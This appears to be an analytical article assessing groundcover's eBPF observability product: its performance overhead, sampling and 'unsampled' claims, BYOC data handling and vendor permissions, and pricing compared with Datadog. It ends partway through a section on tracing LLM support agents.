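The processor time that a probe uses is the cost of running it once, multiplied by how often it runs. groundcover's *Understanding eBPF monitoring performance overhead* cites a benchmark by Cloudflare in which an empty eBPF program took 137 nanoseconds on a kprobe and about 1,670 on a uprobe. Encrypted traffic needs uprobes, so it is the more expensive kind to monitor. Suppose a service receives 3,000 encrypted requests a second and each one triggers four uprobes, two for reading the request and two for writing the response:

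3,000 × 4 × 1,670 ns ≈ 0.02 seconds of processor time per second

That is 2% of one processor core. The true figure would usually be higher, because a real program must also copy the data, and a service that makes its own calls triggers more probes. Cloudflare ran the benchmark in a virtual machine on a laptop, so the ratio between the two kinds of probe is more informative than the absolute times.

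Independent measurements vary widely. At the low end, Ilchev ran Beyla on the control software of a 5G phone network with 50 simulated phones, and its monitoring containers used 0.0015 of a processor core and 110 mebibytes of memory. However, the load was light, and the processor figure covers only the monitoring containers. It leaves out some of the processor time used by eBPF programs, which run while the monitored application is executing. groundcover's guide also cites Ilchev's thesis for the claim that Beyla added at most 0.33 milliseconds to the slowest 1% of responses, but Ilchev measured that maximum with Prometheus, on a network path that Beyla does not monitor.

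An eBPF tool's processor use depends heavily on its choice of probes. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) compared tools for monitoring a host's network traffic under full load. The eBPF programs of netstacklat, the tool it introduces, used about 0.75% of the processor. Those of pwru, which by default probes every kernel function that processes packets, used up to about 25%.

The worst latency figures come from a machine running close to its limit. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports a test on a host with two virtual processors handling 200 requests a second. Turning on eBPF collection reduced throughput by 4.4%, but it raised median latency by 383% and the latency of the slowest 1% of requests by 1,050%. The researchers suspect that the collector and the application were competing for the processor. They did not test lower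 loads, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effect on hosts with spare capacity.

Nobody has published an independent measurement of Flora. In groundcover's own April 2023 test of a Go service handling 3,000 requests a second, Flora added 9% to processor use and nothing to memory. The OpenTelemetry SDK added 59% to processor use and Datadog's software added 249%. Even if those numbers are right, 9% is hard to reconcile with the "near-zero impact on CPU and memory" that groundcover advertises, though it would still be a good result compared with the alternatives. Landau and colleagues cite research in which full SDK-based tracing cut throughput by 38 to 44%.

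A buyer can check this fairly easily, and the busiest hosts are the best ones to test. Linux can report how often each eBPF program runs and how long it takes, and groundcover explains how to read those figures and compare a host that has the sensor with one that doesn't.

### Is the telemetry really unsampled?

groundcover's sensor processes every request, but by default the platform uses "smart sampling to only store a fraction of the traces", according to the company's documentation. It keeps traces of requests that return errors, requests that are unusually slow or fast for the resource, and some normal requests for comparison. The stored traces therefore don't match the company's claim, made when it announced the Series C, that its sensor captures "full-fidelity telemetry, unsampled". groundcover's architecture page is vaguer, describing a sensor that aggregates data and captures raw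 data "based on its internal logic".

The claim is much closer to the truth for metrics. If the sensor counts every request before discarding most of the traces, the error rate and average latency can be exact for the traffic it supports. New Relic, a rival, says in the documentation for its own eBPF tool that metrics are "always complete" while spans are sampled. In its Series A announcement, which was more accurate than its current one, groundcover said that the product "covers everything yet stores only what matters", APMdigest reported.

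The sensor can process every event only if it keeps up. If events arrive faster than the user-space process can read them, the shared memory fills and some events are lost. In one article, groundcover advises engineers to check the dropped-event counters before trusting a dashboard that relies on an overloaded sensor. In the same article, the company says that groundcover "defaults to 100% signal fidelity", which conflicts with its documentation on traces.

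groundcover's sampling is still a good deal better than keeping one request in a hundred at random. It resembles tail sampling, since the sensor decides after it has the response, but it does so on the host and needs no central collector to hold every trace. It would almost certainly keep the failed checkout and the 9.6-second currency conversion. It might discard the cart lookup, which succeeded in a normal 0.02 seconds.

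groundcover can miss faults that look normal. The trace that Yang and colleagues described had an ordinary duration and a success status despite a serious configuration failure, so groundcover could easily discard it. Searches of request bodies cover only stored traces, and groundcover may cut large bodies short. An engineer who searches for "CHF" would probably find the slow conversions but could not reliably count how many others had succeeded.

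Customers can override the default sampling, and groundcover's *Controlling the eBPF sampling mechanism* explains how to keep every trace from a pod or namespace by adding a label, or to keep a single request by adding a header. Customers who keep every trace have to pay to store them, but their processor use may hardly change. In Ilchev's tests, Beyla used about the same processor time at 10% sampling as at 100%, because the probes ran on every call either way.

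Customers can also store less data. An example setting in the documentation limits the sensor to 100 traces a second, not counting those it marks as issues. That is about 3% of requests on a host that handles 3,000 a second. For traces from OpenTelemetry and other outside sources, groundcover advises that it is "often wise to configure some sampling mechanism".

### Open-source alternatives

Open-source software can now do much of Flora's basic work. Grafana Labs donated Beyla's code to OpenTelemetry in May 2025, and it became OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI). It captures spans, connections between services, and the rate, errors and duration of requests without code changes. According to groundcover's guide, version 0.10.0 supported nine languages, including Java, Go and Python, and databases such as PostgreSQL, MySQL and MongoDB. Splunk, a large observability vendor, launched a beta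 version of OBI in 2026, according to *Splunk Introduces OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation and Kubernetes Operator at KubeCon EU 2026* (Cloud Native Now, 2026).

OBI also tries to join the steps of a request into a full trace, which groundcover's documentation presents as a benefit of outside data. According to OpenTelemetry, this generally worked well at OBI's first release for Go, Node.js, Python and PHP, but not for Java's virtual threads, complex thread pools or reactive frameworks, which switch threads often. The developers have since added support for virtual threads.

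OBI is weaker on stability. OpenTelemetry (2026) made a stable version 1.0 its main goal for the year, but OBI had reached only version 0.14.0 by 2 October. That release stopped sending several span details by default (Coralogix, *OBI changelog*, 2026), so teams whose service maps relied on one of them had to change their settings. Grafana Labs still supports Beyla, a stable distribution of much the same code.

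Flora runs on somewhat older kernels than OBI, which generally needs version 5.8 or later. It collects logs and Kubernetes events as well as metrics and traces. It also comes with a database and an interface, which a team using OBI has to find elsewhere. Because groundcover accepts OpenTelemetry data, a customer could in principle collect its traces with OBI and use groundcover to store and search them.

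## Where is the data kept, and who can reach it?

groundcover's sensor copies whole requests and responses, so its traces can contain customers' names, addresses and orders. A vendor of ordinary hosted software would keep these on its own computers. groundcover keeps them in the customer's cloud account and manages the software there, an arrangement called bring your own cloud (BYOC).

BYOC splits the system into a data plane, which processes and stores the customer's data, and a control plane, which manages the data plane and serves the interface. In *BYOC Architecture Tradeoffs and Real World Lessons*, a post on groundcover's site, Hicks (2026) places the data plane in the customer's account and the control plane in the vendor's.

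To set this up, the shop with the failed checkout would open a new account with its cloud provider and give groundcover permission to manage it. groundcover's automation then builds a private network, a Kubernetes cluster and storage in that account. On AWS this takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to groundcover's *Setup BYOC with AWS*. The shop could use its existing AWS account instead, but then only tags and separate subnets would keep groundcover's software apart from its production systems.

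### From the sensor to the database

The log line about order 81734 would travel like this:

1. The sensor on the payment service's host picks up the line.
2. Vector, an open-source program that processes telemetry, prepares the line in the production cluster. groundcover then writes it to object storage, a cheap service for keeping files, such as Amazon S3.
3. The backend, in the separate account, reads the file and loads the line into ClickHouse, the database that holds logs, traces and Kubernetes events.
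4. As the line ages, groundcover moves it out of ClickHouse and back to object storage, where it costs less to keep.

Sending files this way cuts network costs by over 95%, according to groundcover's *High Availability*. It also keeps a busy or broken backend from blocking new logs, which can wait in object storage until the backend catches up.

The count of failed checkouts takes a different route. A component called metrics-ingester combines the counts from sensors on different hosts, and groundcover sends the result over the network to VictoriaMetrics, a database for metrics. VictoriaMetrics accepts the same queries as Prometheus, so customers can connect their existing dashboards.

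### Is cardinality unlimited?

groundcover's *Infrastructure Monitoring* advertises "unlimited metrics cardinality". This is fair as a statement about price, since groundcover charges nothing extra for more label combinations. However, the company's documentation says that metrics-ingester "controls the final metric cardinality" before the data reaches the database, and groundcover's *Bring Your Own Cloud (BYOC) Observability* lists "cardinality control" among the product's features.

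The detail an engineer loses depends on which series the component combines. The large shop with 200 hosts could have up to 10 million series for one metric, and summing the counts across hosts would reduce that maximum to 50,000. The error rate of every endpoint would still be exact, but the engineer could no longer tell from this metric that all the errors came from one faulty host. groundcover's architecture page does not specify which labels the component merges.

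That page describes metrics-ingester as handling metrics from the sensors and lists a separate component for metrics that customers define, so the claim may be more accurate for those. But customers' own metrics can hit a limit before they reach groundcover. OpenTelemetry's SDK caps the number of label combinations to protect the application's memory. Suppose the cap is 2,000 and the shop labels failed checkouts by customer. Once 2,000 customers have had failures, the total remains correct, but a search for the next customer whose checkout fails may show no failures.

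Physical limits also remain. In *Strategies to reduce Prometheus metric cardinality*, a post on groundcover's own site, Churilo (2026) recommends hard limits on the number of series in Prometheus. VictoriaMetrics is a different database, but it also needs memory and disk space for its series.

### Does the data leave the customer's cloud?

groundcover's *Security considerations* says the default deployment "ensures no data ever leaves your cluster". This isn't literally true, because telemetry has to leave the production cluster to reach the backend's cluster, even before anyone opens the interface. groundcover presumably means that no data leaves the customer's cloud. Dotis (2026) makes that claim in *BYOC*, writing that telemetry "never leaves your VPC", the customer's private network within a public cloud.

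It is true of storage. But engineers also have to look at the data, and in the BYOC setup groundcover's own cloud hosts the interface. If an engineer searches for order 81734, the query and its results travel as follows:

```
query     browser  →  groundcover's cloud  →  backend (customer's account)  →  ClickHouse
results   browser  ←  groundcover's cloud  ←  backend (customer's account)  ←  ClickHouse
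```

groundcover describes its cloud as "routing the data from the groundcover backend to the user's browser". The results may include the full body of the checkout request, with the customer's name and address. So the archive stays in the customer's account, but copies of whatever engineers look at pass through groundcover's systems. The same security page that says no data leaves also describes this transfer. It says that the data moves through an encrypted tunnel and that groundcover does not store any of it.

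Some data would leave the cloud account under any design, because the engineer's laptop is outside it. Here the data passes through the vendor on the way, so it matters where the encryption ends. If the data stays encrypted from the backend to the browser, groundcover's servers can't read it. If those servers decrypt the results and encrypt them again, as web gateways often do, the checkout request is briefly readable in their memory. groundcover's public documentation doesn't make clear which happens. Its *Trust Center* lists a data flow diagram, and a customer with strict rules should request it and ask which country the results pass through.

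Customers are still substantially protected because groundcover doesn't store the results. A thief who copied its disks would not get years of customers' logs. An intruder who controlled the live system would be more dangerous, because groundcover's cloud handles both login and routing, which might let the intruder run searches that no engineer had asked for.

The company's AI agent answers questions about telemetry. According to groundcover's *Privacy & Security*, it runs in the customer's deployment and sends relevant query results to Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models. Bedrock does not keep the data or train models on it, and Dotis writes that the service runs in the customer's own AWS account. Azulay told TFiR, a technology news site, that the agent can also use Google's equivalent, but according to the documentation, all requests currently go through Bedrock. If the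 documentation is up to date, a customer on Google Cloud who used the agent would send some telemetry to Amazon. Customers can turn off the AI features.

groundcover also offers two setups that keep more of the system with the customer:

| | BYOC | On-premises | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud or own servers | Customer's cloud or own servers |
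| Interface | groundcover's cloud | Customer's systems | Customer's systems |
| Login | External cloud, through the company's single sign-on | External cloud | Customer's systems |
| Management and upgrades | groundcover | Customer, with help from groundcover | Customer |
| Outside connection | Needed for the interface, login and management | Needed for login | None |

On its architecture page, groundcover describes the risks of third-party exposure as "significantly reduced" under BYOC, and claims to eliminate them only in its other two setups. It says the on-premises version needs an outside cloud only for login, but the same page lists a component called portal that connects on-premises clusters to groundcover's cloud and lets permitted users reach their data.

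### What can groundcover do inside the account?

groundcover's marketing page for BYOC claims that the company "never has direct access to your environment". The setup guides describe broad access to the account that holds the telemetry:

- **Google Cloud.** The customer creates an identity with the Owner role, which gives full control of the project, and lets groundcover's control plane act as that identity, according to groundcover's *Setup BYOC with GCP*.
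- **Azure.** The control plane gets the Owner role on a dedicated subscription. It can give other identities access, but cannot make them administrators, according to groundcover's *Setup BYOC with Azure*.
- **AWS.** Access looks narrower. groundcover's *Setup Managed inCloud with AWS*, an older guide, ties many permissions to tags on groundcover's own resources. But it also allows every possible action on a list of storage locations, which includes reading and deleting files.

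On Google Cloud, the customer must also lift any rule against creating keys for such identities, because some of groundcover's software needs them. Security teams impose that rule because leaked keys can keep working. *Securing customer-owned telemetry planes* (Rabinovich, 2026) cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

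None of this gives groundcover control of the production systems, at least when the customer uses a separate account. groundcover's *BYOC* says network rules stop the company from sending traffic to production workloads. Two of groundcover's IP addresses can reach the backend's Kubernetes controls. The Azure guide adds that groundcover has no access to "customer production data". That is true of the shop's own database, but the sensor has copied the request for order 81734, which is also production data, into the account that groundcover manages. Dotis's claim that vendor access is "walled off from telemetry data" is hard to reconcile with the Owner role, because an owner can usually grant itself any access it lacks.

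The marketing claim is easier to defend if it refers to groundcover's employees. Hicks writes that they cannot impersonate a customer's users by default and need an explicit invitation for access. That rule is sensible for the interface, but the control plane's permissions provide a separate way in, and the customer has to trust groundcover to guard them. groundcover says the control plane complies with two widely used security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Compliance is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't reduce the permissions of an Owner role.

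Other vendors require less access. ClickHouse, which sells its database as a BYOC service, uses a custom Azure role with a specific list of permissions. Cockroach Labs, another database company, has a custom role for managing groups of resources to avoid asking for Azure's Contributor role, which is weaker than Owner.

Redpanda, which sells software for streaming data, is also more open about how its access works. Its software inside the customer's account fetches instructions from the control plane, and the permissions belong to that software, not to Redpanda's staff. An employee who needs emergency access must give a reason and wait for approval. Redpanda lists what crosses the account boundary, with cluster metadata going out and management instructions coming in. The customer's messages go directly between its programs and the cluster.

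Rabinovich, groundcover's chief technology officer, is franker about this than the company is in its marketing. Every BYOC product in Rabinovich's review requires the vendor to hold permissions in the customer's account, and customers should check those permissions even if the raw data never leaves. Rabinovich also discusses the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers reached US government agencies by putting malicious code into an update to SolarWinds' management software. groundcover's control plane would be a similarly attractive target because it can change software in hundreds of customers' accounts. Customers deploy the sensors in production themselves, which should give them some control over what runs there.

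The customer's own employees are the people most likely to read the data. groundcover can restrict a user to the logs and traces of particular clusters or namespaces, but only on the Enterprise plan (Azulay, 2026, *BYOC for Everyone*). A customer on a cheaper plan should think carefully before letting the sensor store full request bodies.

### What happens when something breaks?

In September 2026, groundcover still listed database redundancy as "coming soon!" in its documentation. But on its marketing page, the company already advertises "high availability" and says replication keeps data safe.

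groundcover runs several copies of the programs that receive and forward telemetry, so losing one machine should not interrupt collection. The databases are less protected. If the machine running ClickHouse fails at 14:05, new log lines can wait in object storage, but nobody can search the database until it is running again, including an engineer investigating the 14:03 checkout. The delay might be only a few minutes, but a wider failure at the cloud provider could take down the shop and its monitoring together.

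groundcover also takes a snapshot of the databases' disks every day. groundcover's *Disaster Recovery* says that backups "ensure no loss can occur", which a daily snapshot cannot guarantee. If the metrics disk were destroyed 20 hours after the last snapshot, the customer could lose 20 hours of metrics, because groundcover doesn't move metrics to object storage. Older logs and traces are safer because they are already there. Cloud providers usually keep more than one copy of each disk, so a period without search is much more likely than permanent loss.

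If groundcover's own cloud failed, engineers would lose the interface and the login, possibly at every customer at once. Those who had connected their own dashboards to VictoriaMetrics could still see metrics. Redpanda's *BYOC Architecture* says that Redpanda clusters remain available if they lose contact with the control plane, and groundcover's data plane should likewise keep collecting data. The component that checks alert rules also runs in the customer's account.

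Hicks points out that failures under BYOC are often confined to one customer. This is an advantage over a shared database, where one bad upgrade can affect everyone, but it applies only to the data plane and not to the interface that all customers share.

### Who should want this?

Bring-your-own-cloud most clearly suits a company, such as a hospital or a bank, that must keep its logs in a particular country or under its own control. The company can choose where the logs are stored without having to run the databases itself. If the rules also forbid the data from passing through a vendor's systems, the company may need the on-premises version, which its own engineers have to upgrade.

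Isolating each customer means that groundcover has to maintain many separate installations. Azulay writes that its automation runs "hundreds of isolated single-tenant deployments", which update and recover without manual work. A vendor with one shared system can fix a bug once, but groundcover has to get the fix into every account, each with its own limits and security policies. Before installing groundcover, customers in four Azure regions, including East US, must ask Microsoft to enable a type of database it needs, and approval usually takes up to a day.

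Customers also take on some security work. Rabinovich says that moving telemetry into a company's own network "removes a vendor's cloud from your threat model and adds your own", and cites research by Aqua Security, a cloud security company, that found more than 336,000 Prometheus servers and related programs exposed to the public internet. groundcover configures its own backend, so its customers are less likely to expose servers this way, but they still own the cloud account and have to monitor who has access to it.

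Hicks wrote in March 2026 that hosted software "remains the simpler option" for companies without strict data rules. Later that month Azulay argued that a four-person startup has the same reasons to care about its data as a company of a thousand. The startup may well care as much, but Hicks's advice is more practical. A small team on BYOC needs its own Kubernetes cluster and databases, while a hosted vendor can spread such costs over many customers. A team that wants hosted software will have to buy it from another vendor, since groundcover doesn't sell it.

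## When is a price per host cheaper than a price per gigabyte?

groundcover's price per host suits companies whose machines each produce a lot of data, and it is a poor deal for companies with many quiet machines. At Datadog's list prices for host monitoring and logs, the two cost the same at somewhere between 0.3 and 5 gigabytes of logs per host per day. With a large discount from Datadog, that figure can rise to 16. The range is so wide because Datadog charges mainly for the log lines that customers want to search, and customers differ a lot in how many of those they have.

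### What the two companies charge

groundcover's *Predictable price based on hosts, not data* lists four plans. The three paid ones are also on sale through AWS Marketplace, at the prices in AWS's *Groundcover. The observability platform for engineers and agents*:

| Plan | Price per host per month | On AWS Marketplace, one-month contract | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | | 12 hours of data, no limit on hosts or users |
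| Pro | $30 | $35 | All integrations, single sign-on, standard retention |
| Enterprise | $35 | $40 | Control over which users see what, unlimited retention |
| On-premises | $50 | $50 | Storage and interface on the customer's own systems |

A host can be a Linux machine of any size. groundcover charges for the average number of hosts over the month, not the peak. Suppose a shop runs 200 hosts for 27 days and 400 during a three-day sale. Its average is 220 hosts, so it pays $6,600 on the Pro plan. It would pay $12,000 if the charge were based on the peak.

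A customer with 200 hosts pays an extra $1,000 a month on Pro or Enterprise when buying through AWS. Some buyers may accept that because they have committed to spending a certain amount with AWS, and eligible purchases can count towards that commitment, according to groundcover's *How to reduce log ingestion costs* (2026).

Customers also pay for the cloud resources that run the backend, in addition to these prices and even on the Free plan, and that bill can grow with the volume of data.

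Datadog sells each part of its platform separately. Datadog's *Pricing* gives these list prices for annual contracts:

| Product | List price |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure monitoring, Pro | $15 per host per month |
| Infrastructure monitoring, Enterprise | $23 per host per month |
| Application monitoring, including traces | $31 per host per month, on top of infrastructure |
| Log ingestion | $0.10 per GB |
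| Log indexing, 15-day retention | $1.70 per million events |
| Flex storage for logs | $0.05 per million events stored per month, plus computing |

An event is usually one log line. Ingestion covers receiving it, processing it, and copying it to an archive in the customer's cloud storage. Indexing makes it quick to search and lets it trigger alerts. Flex storage is a cheaper way to keep logs searchable for up to 15 months, but those logs can't trigger alerts.

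Datadog charges by the host as well as by volume. SigNoz, a rival of both Datadog and groundcover, is a clearer example of volume pricing because it charges $0.30 per gigabyte of logs and has no fee per host, according to its *Datadog Logs Pricing* (2026).

### 200 hosts and 2 terabytes of logs a day

Take a company with 200 hosts that together write 2 terabytes of logs a day, in events of 1 kilobyte. That is 2 billion events a day, or 60 billion over 30 days. If the company indexes all of them and buys traces for every host, Datadog's list price is:

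```
ingestion         2,000 GB × 30 days × $0.10      $6,000
indexing          60,000 million × $1.70        $102,000
infrastructure    200 hosts × $15                 $3,000
traces            200 hosts × $31                 $6,200

--------
total per month                                 $117,200
```

Datadog includes five containers per host in that price and charges $1 a month for each additional container bought in advance. At 20 containers per host, this would add $3,000.

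groundcover's fee on the Pro plan is $6,000. The infrastructure is harder to price because groundcover does not publish a sizing guide with costs. Datadog happens to have a useful one, since it also sells a version of its log product that runs in the customer's cloud. For 2 terabytes a day, Datadog's *Cluster Sizing* suggests about 13 virtual processors for storing and searching logs, plus 8 for supporting services. In groundcover's *SaaS vs Self-Hosted Observability* (2026), three AWS machines with four virtual processors each cost $360 a month, or $30 per processor. With those figures, a rough estimate looks like this:

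| Part of the backend | Assumption | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and searching logs | 21 virtual processors at $30 | $630 |
| Metrics, traces and spare capacity | The same again | $630 |
| Disks | 30 days of logs, compressed sixfold to 10 TB, at $0.08 per GB | $800 |
| Storage requests and network traffic | $50 for every 100 GB of logs a day | $1,000 |
| Total | | $3,060 |

groundcover would therefore cost about $9,000 a month in all, and Datadog 13 times as much. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. groundcover's article also prices a system built on Loki, an open-source log database, at about $500 a month for 100 gigabytes a day. Simply multiplying that by 20 gives $10,000 for infrastructure and $16,000 in total, which is still less than a seventh of Datadog's price.

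The gap is wider if both keep logs for 30 days. The groundcover estimate already covers 30 days, but Datadog's price of $1.70 per million events covers only 15. Datadog charges $2.50 for 30 days, which would raise the indexing bill from $102,000 to $150,000.

### Few customers would index everything

A company facing a $102,000 indexing bill would index less. *Datadog Pricing Explained* (Churilo, 2026) gives an example, based on a real groundcover customer, in which the company indexes only 15% of its logs. Events may also be larger than 1 kilobyte, in which case the same volume of logs contains fewer events and costs less to index. Datadog says events typically range from 500 bytes for short system messages to 2 or 3 kilobytes for logs with Kubernetes labels.

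Discounts matter too. Datadog advertises them from 3 billion log events a month, and this company has 60 billion, so it would be unlikely to pay the list price. groundcover cites reports of 20 to 40% off for annual contracts worth more than $5,000 a month. Here is Datadog's total monthly bill under different assumptions:

| Logs indexed | Event size | List price | With 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
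| All | 1 KB | $117,200 | $70,300 |
| All | 3 KB | $49,200 | $29,500 |
| 10% | 1 KB | $25,400 | $15,200 |
| 10% | 3 KB | $18,600 | $11,200 |

groundcover still costs about $9,000 in every row, and it is cheaper in all of them. But in the last row the difference is only about $2,000 a month, well within the error of the infrastructure estimate. At the pessimistic figure of $16,000, groundcover would be the more expensive choice in both discounted cases with 10% indexing. groundcover may of course give discounts as well, as it also offers custom billing plans.

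A company that indexes 10% of its logs gets less for its money. In the failed checkout, a filter that indexes only errors might leave the line about the missing exchange rate in the archive. An engineer could still retrieve it by scanning the archive, for which Datadog charges $0.10 per compressed gigabyte. Scanning a full day of this company's logs would cost about $33, plus the usual price for indexing whatever matches. That is trivial next to the monthly bill. The more serious problems are that the engineer would have to know there was something in the archive to look for, and then wait for the scan during an outage.

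Flex storage would suit many of these logs better. The company could index 10% of its events normally and keep the other 54 billion in Flex for $2,700 a month, which brings the list price with 1-kilobyte events to $28,100 plus computing. SigNoz reports that the smallest computing size starts at $0.05 an hour, but this company would almost certainly need a larger one, and Datadog does not publish those prices. Still, $102,000 is the price of making every log quick to search and able to trigger an alert, so it is misleading as the price of making the logs searchable.

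groundcover's own comparisons with Datadog tend to understate the infrastructure. Churilo sets Datadog's $21,000 ingestion fee for 7 terabytes a day against about $483 a month to keep the same data in Amazon's object storage. That leaves out the computers that process and search it. By Datadog's sizing guide, those would need about 54 virtual processors, or $1,600 a month.

Churilo also describes a team with about 700 hosts and 5 terabytes of logs a day whose annual cost fell from $2.54 million on Datadog to $297,000 on groundcover. At the Enterprise price, groundcover's fee alone is $294,000, which leaves $3,000 a year for infrastructure. The Pro price would leave $45,000. At the rate estimated above, about five cents per gigabyte, the backend would cost $90,000. Including that cost would still leave a saving of around 85%. Churilo presents the figures as what a real team paid, but five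 months later groundcover described them as its "own modeled comparison", not an audited benchmark. Buyers would do better to enter their own numbers in groundcover's calculator, *Compare your true observability cost*, which includes infrastructure.

### 500 small hosts and 10 gigabytes a day

A company with 500 small hosts might together write only 10 gigabytes of logs a day, or 20 megabytes per host. With 1-kilobyte events, Datadog's list price for ingesting and indexing all of the logs is $540 a month. Infrastructure monitoring adds $7,500, for a total of $8,040.

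groundcover's fee is $15,000. The backend might cost another $1,000, mostly for metrics and for machines that have to run however little data arrives. groundcover is therefore about twice as expensive, even before any discount from Datadog, which starts offering them at 500 hosts.

This result depends on traces, which groundcover includes and Datadog sells separately. If the company bought tracing for all 500 hosts, Datadog's price would rise to $23,540 and groundcover would be cheaper. The two cost the same when about 257 of the 500 hosts have Datadog's tracing. Datadog charges only for hosts that send traces, so a company whose other machines run databases or caches would not pay for tracing on them.

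SigNoz would be far cheaper than either. It would charge $90 a month for the logs. It also charges $0.10 per million metric samples, so if each host reported 1,000 metrics once a minute, the metrics would add $2,160. Traces would cost another $0.30 per gigabyte, but the company would have to send more than 45,000 gigabytes of them a month before SigNoz cost as much as groundcover.

Whether a price per host is cheaper depends largely on the size of the hosts. At $30 a month per virtual processor, a host with two processors costs about $60 a month to run, and groundcover's fee adds 50%. A host with 16 processors costs about $480, and the same fee adds only 6%.

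The company could therefore save money by moving its programs onto fewer, larger machines. If it replaced the 500 hosts with 125 that are four times as large, groundcover's monthly total would fall from $16,000 to $4,750. Datadog's would fall less, because more containers would exceed its allowance of five per host. With four containers on each of the old hosts, Datadog would cost about $3,790 after the change, and the difference between the two would shrink from about $8,000 a month to about $1,000. However, each machine failure would then stop four times as many containers, and the smaller monitoring bill may not be worth that risk.

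### Finding the break-even point

The break-even point is easiest to calculate for a company that wants host monitoring and logs but not traces. groundcover costs $15 more per host than Datadog, and the company recovers that difference through lower costs per gigabyte:

```
                            $30 − $15
GB per host per month = --------------------------------------------
                        Datadog's price per GB − backend cost per GB
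```

With 1-kilobyte events and full indexing, Datadog charges $1.80 per gigabyte: $0.10 for ingestion and $1.70 for indexing. The backend costs about $0.05 per gigabyte in the estimate above. Dividing 15 by the $1.75 difference gives a break-even point of about 8.6 gigabytes per host per month, or 0.3 gigabytes a day. The 500 small hosts would reach it at a combined 150 gigabytes or so a day, fifteen times what they produce.

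| Logs indexed | Event size | Datadog's list price per GB | Break-even, GB per host per day | Break-even with 40% off Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 KB | $1.80 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All | 3 KB | $0.67 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 KB | $0.27 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 3 KB | $0.16 | 4.7 | 16 |

The company with 200 hosts produces 10 gigabytes per host per day, which is above every break-even figure in the table except the last. Datadog would therefore cost it less than groundcover only in that last case, with no traces, a 40% discount and 10% of large events indexed. SigNoz has no host fee to offset groundcover's, and the break-even point against it is about 4 gigabytes per host per day for logs alone.

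Datadog charges $46 per host when a company wants traces on every host. groundcover is then cheaper at almost any log volume, unless the backend costs more than $16 per host or Datadog gives a large discount.

Cardinality can also change which platform is cheaper, because Datadog charges for extra custom metrics and groundcover doesn't. Datadog's Pro plan includes 100 custom metrics per host, so 200 hosts get 20,000. Each combination of label values counts as a metric, so a shop that adds a currency label with 30 values to a metric that already has 5,000 combinations could reach 150,000. Datadog doesn't list a price for the extra 130,000, but SigNoz puts it at $5 per 100 metrics, or $6,500 a month, and Churilo puts it at $1 per 100, or $1,300 a month.

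Running open-source software without a vendor could be cheaper still. A groundcover article quotes an estimate of $6,000 to $8,000 a month for the engineering time needed to maintain such a system at around 500 hosts. groundcover's own fee for 500 hosts is $15,000 a month, and the infrastructure would probably cost a similar amount either way, so an experienced team might save money by doing the work itself. A team new to these tools might not, because according to the same article it would need 1 to 1.5 full-time engineers, each costing at least $290,000 in the first year, or about $24,000 a month.

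### What TRM Labs and b.well saved

groundcover's main evidence from real bills is two customers that it featured in its Series C post. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments to detect crime, cut its observability costs by over 80% while collecting more than twice as much data. The cost of each unit of data therefore fell by at least 90%. The claim comes from a TRM engineer, Shaffer (2026), in *eBPF at Scale*, which TRM published on its own blog and groundcover then republished.

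The saving is plausible. TRM's previous vendor charged for every event and query, and TRM had been discarding all but a few dozen of the hundreds of metrics Kubernetes provides. But Shaffer doesn't name the vendor, give any dollar amounts, or say whether the new cost includes TRM's cloud bill for the backend. TRM also had to build a separate pipeline for services on a hosting platform that eBPF couldn't reach, and migrate more than 100 dashboards. groundcover's copy of Shaffer's article lists an 85% reduction in troubleshooting time at the top, but the article itself doesn't mention that figure.

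The groundcover customer story *b.well Debugs AI-Scale Healthcare Workloads Without Sampling or Surprise Bills* reports that b.well, which runs a platform for health records, cut its monthly spending from between $15,000 and $30,000 to less than $10,000, while taking in roughly ten times more application data. That is a saving of at least a third from the bottom of the old range, or at least two-thirds from the top.

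b.well had kept 25% of traces from production and 5% from its other systems. Keeping everything multiplies the production traces by four and the others by twenty, so a large part of the tenfold increase may have come from test systems. Those traces were useful in b.well's case, since they helped engineers find a 30-second delay during performance tests before a major launch. Azulay writes that b.well had "dropped logs entirely to survive the bill". The customer story has a less dramatic version, in which b.well kept its logs in a separate Grafana system.

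TRM's result is probably better than most. groundcover's *The Datadog alternative your team actually wants* gives an average cost reduction of 50%, and BigBasket, an online grocer, also reported 50%. Companies with the most to gain are the most likely to switch, and vendors publish their best results, so a typical company considering groundcover would probably save less than these customers did.

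A fair comparison would use the same data, retention period and features on both platforms. It would account for the cloud bill, the cost of migration, the best renewal price the old vendor offered, and what the customer could have saved by staying with that vendor and cutting useless data. TRM was unusually well placed to do much of this because it ran both platforms side by side during the migration and, for some services, sent them identical data. One month's invoices from both vendors and the cloud provider, with the number of gigabytes each platform stored, would be far more informative than the 80% figure.

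## How are AI models and agents monitored in production?

A call to a language model can succeed by the usual measures and still go badly wrong. Suppose the shop with the failed checkout adds a support agent. A customer returns a coat and asks when the $120 refund will arrive. Within ten seconds, the agent wrongly replies that no refund is due. Charts of errors and response times look normal, because they don't measure whether the reply is true. An agent can also give the right answer at ten times the necessary cost, or include another customer's address in it.

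Companies therefore record more about a model call than about most other requests. The record usually includes the model's name, the prompt (the text sent to the model), the response, how long the call took and why the model stopped. It also includes the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Providers charge by the token, so monitoring software can work out the cost of each call. For an agent, the record should also include every tool call, with its arguments and result. Some companies add a quality score from a fixed rule, a person or a second language model.

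### One refund question

The support agent made six model calls and four tool calls to answer the customer. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes how such a trace looks, with one span for the agent's whole run and a span inside it for each model call (`chat`) and tool call (`execute_tool`). If the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the trace would be:

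```
                                     time   tokens in   out   cost      result
invoke_agent support                 9.3 s     24,800   620   $0.0837   ok
  chat                               0.6 s        600    20   $0.0021   ok
  chat                               1.4 s      3,000   100   $0.0105   ok
  execute_tool get_order    80512    0.1 s                              1 order
  chat                               1.5 s      5,000   100   $0.0165   ok
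  execute_tool find_refund  80512    0.1 s                              0 refunds
  chat                               1.5 s      5,200   100   $0.0171   ok
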